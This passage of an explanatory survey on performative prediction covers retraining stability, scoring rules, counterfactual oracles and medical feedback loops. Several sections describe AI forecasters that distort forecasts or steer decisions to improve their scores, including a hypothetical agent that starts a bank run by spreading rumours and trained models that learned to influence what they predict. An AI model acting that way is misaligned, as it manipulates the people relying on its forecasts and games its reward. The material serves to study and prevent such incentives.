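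Stable models are harder to find when they have many parameters. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that just past the threshold of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, finding even one stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Computer scientists expect that no efficient general method exists for that problem. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly. However, it concerns the worst cases, and the bridge example shows that some cases past the threshold are easy.

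### Many forecasters and chaos

An update rate that is safe for one forecaster may be unsafe for a crowd. Suppose that n apps forecast the delay on the bridge, that each has an influence of 0.5, and that each uses an update rate of 0.2. The delay is now 60 minus half the sum of all the forecasts. If the apps agree with each other, their shared error changes each week by a factor of

1 − 0.2 × (1 + 0.5n).

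For a single app this factor is 0.7, and the error dies away smoothly. With 10 apps it is −0.2, and the error shrinks faster. With 17 it is −0.9, so the forecasts swing back and forth but still settle. With 18 it is −1 and the swings never die out, and with more apps they grow.

The apps don't have to agree at the start. They all learn from the same delay, so the differences between them shrink by a fifth each week, while the shared swing remains. Testing any one app alone would not reveal the problem. The apps' total influence matters more than their number. If 18 apps divided a single app's audience, their combined influence would still be 0.5, and the forecasts would settle as easily as before.

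These swings are regular rather than chaotic, but Piliouras and Yu (2022) proved in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that retraining can also produce chaos. They were thinking of markets where several hedge funds forecast the same price and move it when they trade. In their model, each forecaster predicts an outcome from two features and divides a total weight of 1 between the features. The outcome moves against the forecasts, in proportion to the forecasters' collective influence. After every round, each forecaster shifts weight towards the feature that would have reduced its error. The shift follows a standard rule called exponentiated gradient, which multiplies the weights by exponential factors and then rescales them to add up to 1.

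For any fixed update rate that the forecasters share, this process is chaotic in Li and Yorke's formal sense once their collective influence exceeds some level. This means there is an uncountable set of starting points for which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but also keep moving apart. No other part of the model is chaotic. The features and the noise come from a fixed distribution, and the outcome responds linearly to the forecasts.

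In one of the simulations, the update rate is 0.05, the collective influence is 14, and the stable weight on the first feature is 0.7. Starting from 0.2, the weight moves to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and then 0.47. Near 0.7, any deviation from that value changes sign and slightly more than doubles at each step, much as it does near the fixed point of the logistic map. The deviations cannot grow forever because the weight must stay between 0 and 1, and the update rule keeps sending it back across that range. The irregular motion persisted when Piliouras and Yu gave the forecaster noisy estimates of its error.

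The proof assumes that the forecasts' influence on the outcome is linear and self-defeating, that there are two features that are not too strongly correlated, and that every forecaster uses the same fixed update rate. It follows forecasters that all start from the same model. Li-Yorke chaos also does not guarantee a positive Lyapunov exponent from typical starting points, so the simulations are the better evidence that ordinary runs are unpredictable.

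Piliouras and Yu also proved that, under mild conditions, the forecasters converge if their influence is fixed and their update rates are low enough. How low depends on the forecasters' combined influence, which no single forecaster may know. If newcomers add to that influence, a rate that was safe last year can become unsafe without anyone changing it. The theorem is therefore a good reason to monitor combined influence, but it does not establish how close any real market is to the threshold.

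### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Even when retraining settles, it may settle on a poor model. For the bridge, the stable forecast is also optimal, because its error is zero. That changes when outcomes are partly random. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version of their example, the chance of heads is

0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5).

A forecast of 75% is stable because heads comes up 75% of the time when the forecaster announces it. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although heads then comes up only 77% of the time. This higher forecast is less honest, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable.

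That difference is small, and Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that it must be in some settings. In those settings, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. The bound is loose when L is large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

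In their example, the data point is z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². The first term rewards the model for moving in the same direction as the data, and the second charges it for size. Substituting z gives

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ) × θ².

The stable model is θ = 0. If ε is greater than γ/(2β), the bracket is negative, so θ = 0 is the worst choice and the best models are the largest ones allowed. But retraining still converges to θ = 0 as long as ε is below γ/β.

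Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, with θ between −1 and 1. Starting from θ = 1, one of the two best models, retraining gives 0.75, then 0.56, and so on towards 0. The performative risk rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08, and so on towards its maximum of 0. Each new model does better than the last on the data the last one produced, so a developer who checked each update only on existing data would approve every step, even though each model does worse than the last once the data respond to it.

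Miller and colleagues recommend estimating the distribution map first and then choosing the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. For some simple kinds of response, including shifts proportional to θ, this search can be manageable even if the response is strong. But it requires information that retraining alone doesn't provide. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can confirm that a model is stable from the data it produces, but to confirm that it is optimal they have to know what data every other model would produce. They may have to deploy some of those models to find out, and in a bank or an epidemic each trial is an intervention with its own risks.

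### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to Morgenstern in 1954 with proofs. Both proofs relied on fixed-point theorems, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025).

Suppose the delay at the bridge is always between 0 and 60 minutes and varies continuously with the forecast. Since a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 60 can't be too low, some forecast from 0 to 60 must equal the delay it produces. With b = −1.2, that forecast is 27.3 minutes. This argument proves that an accurate forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it, and plain retraining moves away from it.

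The argument also fails when the response jumps, which is common where people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some level, and cites evidence from Wisconsin that the real chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. Suppose a student has a 40% chance without help and an 80% chance with it, and the cutoff is 60%. No forecast can be correct, because any forecast below 60% brings help and raises the chance to 80%, while any forecast of 60% or more means no help and leaves the chance at 40%.

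Perdomo avoids this problem by letting the forecaster randomise. If it forecasts 60% for half of such students and just under 60% for the other half, half of them get help. On average 60% of them graduate, which matches the forecast. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can efficiently find randomised forecasts that are *multicalibrated*, however outcomes respond to them. This means that among all the cases with a forecast of 30%, for example, the event happens in about 30%, and the same is true within each of many groups chosen in advance.

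One algorithm achieves this by using its past errors to choose new forecasts. For each candidate forecast, it adds up those errors, giving more weight to occasions when the forecast and the circumstances were similar. A positive total means that similar forecasts have been too low, and a negative total means they have been too high. The algorithm then picks a forecast for which the total is zero, or an extreme forecast if none does. After training, it makes a new forecast by applying one of its past rules, chosen at random.

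The forecaster does not need to know how people respond to the forecast, and it needs roughly as much data as if nobody responded. Perdomo assumes, however, that outcomes stay within a bounded range and that forecasts change only the outcomes, not the features the forecaster uses. An applicant who rearranges her finances to get a better score from a credit model would violate the second assumption.

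Farina and Perdomo dropped that condition. Their result covers *no-regret* algorithms, whose average loss over a long run approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Many common training methods have this property. They proved that if a forecaster runs such an algorithm and then picks at random among all the models it has produced, the mixture is performatively stable, however the population responds. This is because a no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, and a population that responds to a model can do no more harm than such an opponent.

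The result also holds for many forecasters at once, however strong their combined influence, and for people who remember earlier models. It is consistent with the chaos that Piliouras and Yu found, because their forecasters keep a fixed update rate, while the gradient methods that Farina and Perdomo analyse take smaller and smaller steps. The new guarantee also applies to the average over a whole run, so individual forecasts can still swing widely during the run.

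Forecasts that settle in the long run can still swing widely at first. Suppose that 18 apps, each with an influence of 0.5, forecast the average of all the delays so far. Their update rate is 1 in the first week, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. Their forecasts eventually settle, but a shared starting error of a hundredth of a minute grows 126-fold by the fifth forecast, to more than a minute, before it begins to shrink. This hardly matters on a bridge. But in a system with a limit that it must never cross, the early swings could cause damage that a guarantee about the long-run average would not prevent.

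Another practical limit is the number of models a forecaster has to release. A large platform may collect data every day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. With the basic no-regret method, halving the permitted error can take four times as many releases. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, found a method for which each halving adds a roughly fixed number of releases, proportional to the number of parameters. They proved that, at high accuracy, no method can do much better in the worst case. If the influence on the data is weak enough for the original convergence theorem to apply, the forecaster can replace the mixture with a single model, the average of those in it.

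### Valid forecasts of bad outcomes

All these methods make forecasts match what happens after people respond, but they do not improve the outcome and may not make the forecasts informative. Perdomo gives an example in which an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster that randomises between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated. But the event then happens about half the time, and the average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, with an average squared error of 0.01.

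A forecast of 100% would do equally well, because the event would then happen 99% of the time. If the event is a bank failure, the two forecasts are equally accurate, but the bank will probably fail if the forecast is 100%. Performative optimality does not distinguish between them when the loss measures only accuracy, so it does not explain why a forecaster might pick one over the other. Perdomo notes that the loss can measure the outcome itself instead. Whoever trains the model then has to decide which outcomes are good, and the model's forecasts are used to influence events as well as predict them.

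The student near the cutoff shows how validity can conflict with the purpose of a forecast. The randomised forecast of about 60% is valid only because the school withholds help half the time. Two conditional forecasts, 40% without help and 80% with it, would show the school what its help achieves. Even a forecast of 40% for every such student would serve them better than the valid one, because all of them would get help and 80% would graduate, though the forecast would be too low by 40 percentage points on average.

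## Why rewarding accuracy can lead a forecaster to influence events

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy can improve its score by learning more about an event. If people respond to its forecasts, it can also improve its score by publishing forecasts that make the event easier to predict. The standard ways of rewarding forecasters assume that forecasts cannot affect events in this way.

### Proper scoring rules

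A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a score. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if stating any other probability gives them a worse average score. The Brier score, a common example, is the squared error. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain gets a Brier score of 0.49 (0.7²) if it rains and 0.09 (0.3²) if it stays dry.

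If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is p, the average squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) use this split to explain the incentive to influence events. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and is zero for an honest forecast. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when q is 50% and zero when the event is certain or impossible.

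Rain does not respond to forecasts, so a weather forecaster can reduce only the first term. But if q depends on p, a forecast that pushes q towards 0 or 1 reduces the second term, and this reduction can be larger than the amount that inaccuracy adds to the first. Boeken and colleagues point out that McCarthy's 1956 work on scoring rules explicitly assumed that the forecaster could not influence the event.

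### A bank run with three honest forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In a slightly simplified version of their example,

chance of a run = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.9).

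The product is zero at 10%, 50% and 90%, so each of those forecasts is exactly right once people have read it.

| Forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 6.8% | 0.067 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 99.7% | 93.2% | 0.067 |

The forecasts in the three middle rows are equally honest, but 10% and 90% score better than 50%. They also score the same as each other, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer a calm bank to a probable run. If the highest self-consistent forecast were 95% instead of 90%, its expected error would be only 0.0475, and announcing the run would score better than announcing calm. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for an event that either happens or doesn't, the best-scoring honest forecast is always the lowest or the highest one available.

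The best forecasts, in the first and last rows, exaggerate and so are not honest, like the optimal forecast of the coin in the previous section.

The best-scoring forecast can also be the most harmful. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, extra care cuts the risk from 90% to 20%. A forecast of 90% would save most of these patients, but its expected squared error would be 0.65. With a forecast of exactly 70%, they get no extra care and 90% of them die, but the expected error is 0.13, the lowest that any forecast can achieve.

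### How large the distortion can be

Under the Brier score, the best forecast of a yes-or-no event satisfies

p − q = s × (p − 0.5),

unless it is 0% or 100%. Here s is the slope of the response, or how much the chance of the event changes for each unit of change in the forecast. For the coin, s was 0.2 and the optimal forecast was about 83%, which was too high by 0.2 × 33, or almost 7 percentage points. The error can never exceed half the steepest slope, so a forecaster with little influence has little to gain from distortion. If each extra point in the forecast moves the true chance by at most a tenth of a point, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most 5 points.

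Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no events, choosing a different proper scoring rule can make this error as small as one likes if the slope has a known limit. However, any such rule has to penalise mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Their example is paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. The rule would still favour one extreme among the honest forecasts.

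With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. When the forecaster's influence is small, the smallest error bound that any such rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. Forecasts of prices, case numbers or electricity demand usually have many possible outcomes, so this limit usually applies to them.

The simulations suggest typical errors are smaller than the worst case but not negligible. For yes-or-no events with slopes up to 0.5, the largest errors matched the theoretical limit. Oesterheld and colleagues also generated random linear responses with five possible outcomes and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. The average distance between the forecast probabilities and the true ones was 0.10, and in a quarter of cases it was above 0.138. These calculations assume an ideal score-maximiser, and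 a trained program might not find the same forecasts.

### Which kinds of training create the incentive

Rewarding accuracy can give a forecaster an incentive to influence events only if its forecasts are scored against outcomes that those forecasts influenced, because a score based on any other outcome cannot reward influence. Whether the incentive arises also depends on how the training method uses those outcomes.

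Ordinary supervised training treats each recorded outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it. In the bank example, a program that starts with a forecast of 45% and retrains this way moves down to 10% and stops there. Reinforcement learning on published forecasts, by contrast, gives credit to a forecast for the outcome it helped to cause. From 45%, small changes that improve the score move the program past 10% to the exaggerated forecast of 0.3%.

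Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of the first kind lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts under suitable conditions. These methods include repeated retraining, no-regret learning and prediction markets in which each trader is small. The program's starting point then determines which self-consistent forecast it reaches. These methods remove the incentive to influence events but do not protect the bank, because a program that starts at 55% still reaches 90% through retraining.

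A developer can also create the incentive without meaning to. Hudson lists several ways this can happen, including when a model learns to search for the forecast with the best expected score, and when a model trained on historical data behaves differently once it has influence. Selection outside the training algorithm is another way. Customers who keep buying from whichever forecaster has the best record favour forecasters that made their own predictions come true, even if nobody trained them to do so.

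### What trained models have done

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change that a program causes in its own data. They call an incentive to cause such a change *hidden* if the training method does not lead the program to act on it.

In one test, a program must predict two random numbers that each average zero. The best immediate forecast is zero for both. But if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The program can therefore accept a larger error now in return for a smaller one later.

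Programs that learned by ordinary gradient descent almost never made the distorted forecast. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. With large populations, the programs often made the distorted forecast, even though the scoring rule had not changed. The copying step compared learners after their earlier forecasts had taken effect, so it favoured those that had made their own task easier.

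A second test showed that a program set to maximise only its immediate reward can still learn to favour choices that increase later rewards. The program played a game in which each choice affected its reward in the next round. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, settled on the choice that increased the next round's reward. It tended to make the same choice in successive rounds, so it credited the current choice with a reward that came from the previous one.

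Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the effect by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner would benefit from each distortion. This worked well in both simple tests but failed in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made recommendations more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further.

Hudson deliberately trained models to influence events by letting the training reward forecasts for their effect on a simulated decision-maker. The models became more accurate about the action the decision-maker chose and less accurate about the alternatives, and the decision-maker's benefit stopped rising early in training.

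Trained models have learned to influence what they predict, but both studies used small artificial settings, not deployed systems. Finding that a real recommender changes its users' tastes would not be enough to show that the incentive was responsible, because tastes in the simulated recommender also drifted under ordinary training. Only the extra drift under population-based training was evidence of the incentive's effect. The operator of a deployed system would have to compare training methods on similar groups of users to find the same evidence.

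### Scoring forecasts that nobody saw

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes the *counterfactual oracle* as a way to remove the reward for influence. An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. In a small, random share of cases, an automatic system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer. In all other cases people read the answer, and the oracle's reward is zero whatever happens. Only unread answers can be rewarded, so the oracle's best policy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer.

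In one experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when investors had not read its forecasts. But for a company that would have earned 6, it forecast 6, and once investors had read this the company earned 7.8. The self-consistent forecast, which would have matched the profit after publication, was 10.5. Every published forecast was too low in the same way.

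Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that anyone who reads the answer already knows its premise is false. This is a serious problem for an investor, but less so for someone who wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating forecasts. A town that asks about flooding, for example, needs to know what will happen if it does nothing.

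If the system hides 1% of its answers, the method also yields only one scored example for every hundred questions, and people have to manage without each hidden forecast. They cannot simply ask a second oracle, because the first might then predict the effects of the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only inside the oracle's planning model. This avoids both drawbacks, but the forecasts are then only as good as that model.

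### Conditional forecasts and competition

Conditional forecasts, which an agent that intervenes needs anyway, can avoid the problem of the false premise. If a forecast affects an event only through the action someone takes, then the chance of the event given each action does not depend on the forecast. But a forecaster can still gain by influencing which action the person takes.

Suppose a regulator is choosing between two rescue plans for a bank. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports these probabilities honestly, the regulator chooses A, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If it reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the regulator chooses B, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The false forecast for A goes undetected because nobody tries that plan. The numbers come from an example that Boeken and colleagues adapted from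 Othman and Sandholm.

Boeken and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate of the outcome's unpredictability from the score. If the event happens in a fraction h of n similar cases, the forecaster's penalty is

(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

On average this equals (p − q)², the forecast's own error. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering the regulator towards plan B, but it also loses nothing, since the false forecast for plan A still goes untested. The three honest forecasts of a bank run all score the same. The method also needs at least two observed outcomes for each action, which is a problem if the question is whether a particular bank will fail this week.

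Hudson instead has two or more forecasters compete by making conditional forecasts, and scores each one on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. The regulator considers only the most favourable forecast for each plan and chooses the plan that looks best.

If both forecasters report 20% for plan A, the regulator chooses B, and both score zero because they are equally accurate. Either one can do better by reporting the true 50%. The regulator then chooses A, and the honest forecaster's expected score is 0.09 because its expected error is 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34. A more predictable outcome reduces both forecasters' errors equally, so it doesn't change their scores.

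Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the regulator chooses the best plan and the forecasts for that plan are honest. In simulations with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained on this competitive score became more accurate about all the actions. Models that had already learned to distort their forecasts did so less after this training.

The proofs assume that the forecasters have the same information. Suppose the regulator averages the two forecasts, which Hudson showed to work for two equally informed forecasters, but one forecaster has no information and always reports 50%. If the informed forecaster is honest, the regulator chooses A and the two tie. If it reports 20% for A instead, the averages are 35% for A and 37.5% for B, so the regulator chooses B and the informed forecaster wins by about 0.06. Training two copies of the same model would reduce this problem, but both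 copies would miss the same things.

Competition is weaker protection when forecasters can do more than publish forecasts. Suppose every forecaster puts the chance of a run at 10%. One then changes its forecast to 90% and starts a run by spreading rumours or withdrawing its own money. Its squared error is 0.01 and its rivals' is 0.81, so it wins by 0.80, whereas honest forecasting would have given it no advantage. Competitive scoring removes the gain from events that all the forecasters predict equally well, but a forecaster that secretly plans an event can predict it better than its rivals. An AI agent with control authority or a trading program that can move the prices it forecasts may be in this position.

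### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, an AI safety organisation, are developing a system called Scientist AI. Its central part is a predictor meant to have no goals, and so no preference among outcomes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the proposal, concedes that even a pure predictor could in effect choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.

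*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed set of data to give the probabilities that follow from those data by Bayes' rule. The training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that no reward, update or choice between versions of the predictor may depend on the effects its published forecasts would have. This would rule out reinforcement learning on real outcomes, as well as the copying step that caused problems in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

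The predictor still has to model how its forecasts affect events. For the bank, a separate program would query it for the chance of a run if the system published 5%, 10%, 15% and so on, and would look for published forecasts that equal the resulting chance of a run. If it found that 10%, 50% and 90% all did, it would choose among them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as picking the least harmful. It would also withhold any forecast that the predictor expected to raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

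Heitzig argues that any rule for choosing among self-consistent answers leaves a way to influence events that a capable system could learn to use. The alternative is to report a range that stays correct whichever part of it people act on. For simple questions, under a mild assumption about how people respond, this range extends from the chance with no forecast to the value that repeatedly correcting the forecast would reach. If the bank had a 20% chance of a run with no forecast, the range would be 10% to 20%. A range that had to include every self-consistent forecast would span at least 10% to 90%, which would be little help to a depositor.

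Bengio and colleagues support their design with a bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Suppose randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a thousand. The proof is short if we assume that C has a limit. It is harder to show that R and C are both small. The argument is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are rare by chance and which the training doesn't reward. That is plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a working system.

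The system is also unfinished. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say in *The Scientist AI* that getting accurate answers to questions such as "what if you published this forecast?" remains an open problem.

Even if the predictor works, the safety argument by Bengio and colleagues covers only part of the risk. It excludes honest mistakes, agents that developers build around the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. It also relies on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Withholding one could be the most dangerous option when a power grid needs a decision within seconds or a town lies below a failing dam.

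## Why past data and small trials can mislead about an intervention

Even a predictor with no stake in the outcome has to learn from records. Once people act on its forecasts, those records include the effects of their actions.

### Events that an action prevented

Suppose a hospital's model flags 1,000 patients, each with a 30% risk of a dangerous infection. Without treatment, about 300 would fall ill. The doctors treat all of them, the treatment prevents 90% of the infections, and about 30 patients fall ill. In the hospital's records, only 3% of patients like these now develop the infection. If the developers retrain the model on those records, it will forecast a 3% risk for the next 1,000 such patients. The doctors will then see no reason to treat them, and about 300 will fall ill.

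The forecast of 3% is right for patients who get the treatment. But the doctors need a forecast of what happens without it, and the records don't contain one. They would see 30 infections among 1,000 treated patients if the treatment had prevented 270, but also if it had done nothing and the patients were never at much risk. When people avert a disaster, the same ambiguity leads the public to doubt that the danger was real.

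After the 300 infections, another round of retraining brings back the 30% forecast and the treatment. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) proves that such an alternation can be permanent, like the one in the bridge forecasts. Even forecasts that settle can lead to poor treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. The score might settle at 30%, which prompts a milder treatment that leaves the patient's risk at 30%.

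Retraining can also hide a cause. In another example from Liley and colleagues, a model shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. A new model trained on the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger.

This problem arises in practice. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that family doctors in Scotland could already see and act on one version of a risk score while researchers were developing the next. A model's data may also reflect other models' interventions. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, a researcher who simulated such effects warns that any carelessly deployed model can disrupt current and future models.

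Prevented events also distort monitoring of a model's accuracy. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose real accuracy never changed. When the model raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of its alarms that seemed correct fell by about 65%, and the share of events it seemed to catch fell by about 40%. A hospital that trusted those figures might switch off a model that was preventing events.

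### Accurate models that do harm

A harmful model can also look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. The centre then reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good forecast, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most.

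The table uses invented survival rates for 1,000 patients of each kind. Its last column is the *AUC*, a common measure of accuracy. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a more favorable forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, slow-growing | Survivors out of 2,000 | AUC |
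|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40% | 70% | 1,100 | 0.65 |
| Slow-growing only | 20% | 70% | 900 | 0.75 |
| No one | 20% | 68% | 880 | 0.74 |

A centre that used to treat everyone loses 200 more patients within six months after adopting the model, and the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the gap between the groups has widened. A second centre that used to treat no one adopts the same model and rule. Its AUC also rises slightly, but 20 more of its patients survive. From then on the two centres have identical records, so no accuracy score calculated from those records can show which centre did harm.

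Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two groups of patients and a centre that previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps both groups and the centre gives it only to the group with the better forecast, the AUC cannot fall. A model can be highly accurate on historical data and still do harm, depending on whom the centre treated before and how treatment affects each group. In simulations, harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. The proofs do not cover centres that previously treated some patients and not others, which is probably the more common situation.

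Checking calibration, or whether events happen as often as the model forecasts, doesn't show whether a model helps or harms patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model stays well calibrated after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment has no effect. Useful and harmful models therefore both lose their calibration. In the first centre, the model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. Retraining would lower the forecast to 20% and make the decision not to treat them look even better.

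Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a similar loop. A model gives a transplant patient with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival. The hospital requires at least a 10% chance before it offers a machine that oxygenates the blood, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model forecasts a 0% chance for similar patients. If the machine later improves enough to save these patients, nobody finds out.

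A prediction can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome, a case that *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* discusses separately. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, they cannot learn that the treatment would have failed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less data. Doing this at the first radiotherapy centre would remove most of the recent evidence about fast-growing tumours.

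### When a new policy changes the old pattern

Past data can mislead even if no model has influenced them, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists were using past data to estimate relations between quantities such as inflation and unemployment, then using those relations to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the relations depend on people's expectations, which depend in turn on the policy in force. A relation estimated under one policy may therefore change under another.

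Suppose that, in percent,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

For years, a central bank has kept inflation near 2%, with some accidental ups and downs, and people expect 2%. In the data, each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. A model fitted to those data forecasts that raising inflation to 6% would cut unemployment from 5% to 3%. This may well happen in the first year, but once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% and inflation stays higher. A one-year trial would make the policy look successful.

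The critique still allows some use of past data. If inflation rises to 2.3%, well within its usual range, people may not change their expectations, and the old relation would still be a good guide. For larger changes, Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that policy doesn't affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology, though modellers still have to judge which things those are. King and Mertens count economics among the fields that have built such responses into their methods, and contrast it with many other practical uses of prediction.

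### When good control leaves too little to learn from

A controller can make its own data misleading even if nobody responds to it. A good thermostat makes the heater burn more fuel on cold days to keep the room at 20 degrees. The records show fuel use going up and down while the room temperature stays the same. A program that looked only at the correlation between the two would conclude that the heater doesn't affect the room temperature.

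An *adaptive controller*, which keeps re-estimating its model of the system while it runs, can get into trouble this way. Suppose that

next deviation = 1.2 × deviation + action.

The controller estimates the factor of 1.2 and chooses the action that cancels the deviation. After a long period of success, the deviations are too small to distinguish from measurement errors. If the controller also gradually discounts old data, its estimate starts to drift. If the estimate falls to 0.1, the action becomes −0.1 × deviation, which is much too weak, and deviations grow by 10% per step. A deviation of 0.001 reaches 1 after 73 steps. The controller then relearns the true factor from these large swings, and the system stays calm until the estimate drifts again.

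Engineers call this *bursting*, which Brian Anderson analysed in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). A long calm record is therefore weak evidence that an adaptive controller still has a correct model, because the calm may be causing the model to go wrong.

The remedy is to keep disturbing the system a little. In 1960, the Soviet control theorist A. A. Feldbaum introduced *dual control*, in which a controller chooses each action partly for its immediate effect and partly to learn about the system. The best compromise is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so engineers approximate it, for example by adding small random changes to the controller's actions.

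Suppose a system's own random disturbances have a typical size of 1, and a controller adds nudges of size d for n steps. The controller can then estimate the effect of its actions to within about 1/(d√n). Reaching an accuracy of 0.1 takes 10,000 steps with nudges of 0.1, but 2,500 with nudges of 0.2. If the harm from a nudge is proportional to the square of its size, the larger nudges do four times as much harm per step for a quarter as many steps, so the total harm is the same. Small nudges are better if the system has a limit it must never cross, but large ones are better if the system changes quickly, because the effect being measured may change before a longer trial ends.

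### Why a pilot may not scale

Trying an intervention on a small scale first seems prudent, but its effects may not grow in proportion to its size. In financial markets, a common rule of thumb for how far an order moves the price is

price move ÷ daily volatility ≈ √(order size ÷ daily trading volume),

where daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change. An order for 0.01% of the day's volume moves the price by about 1% of daily volatility, and an order for 10% moves it by about 32%.

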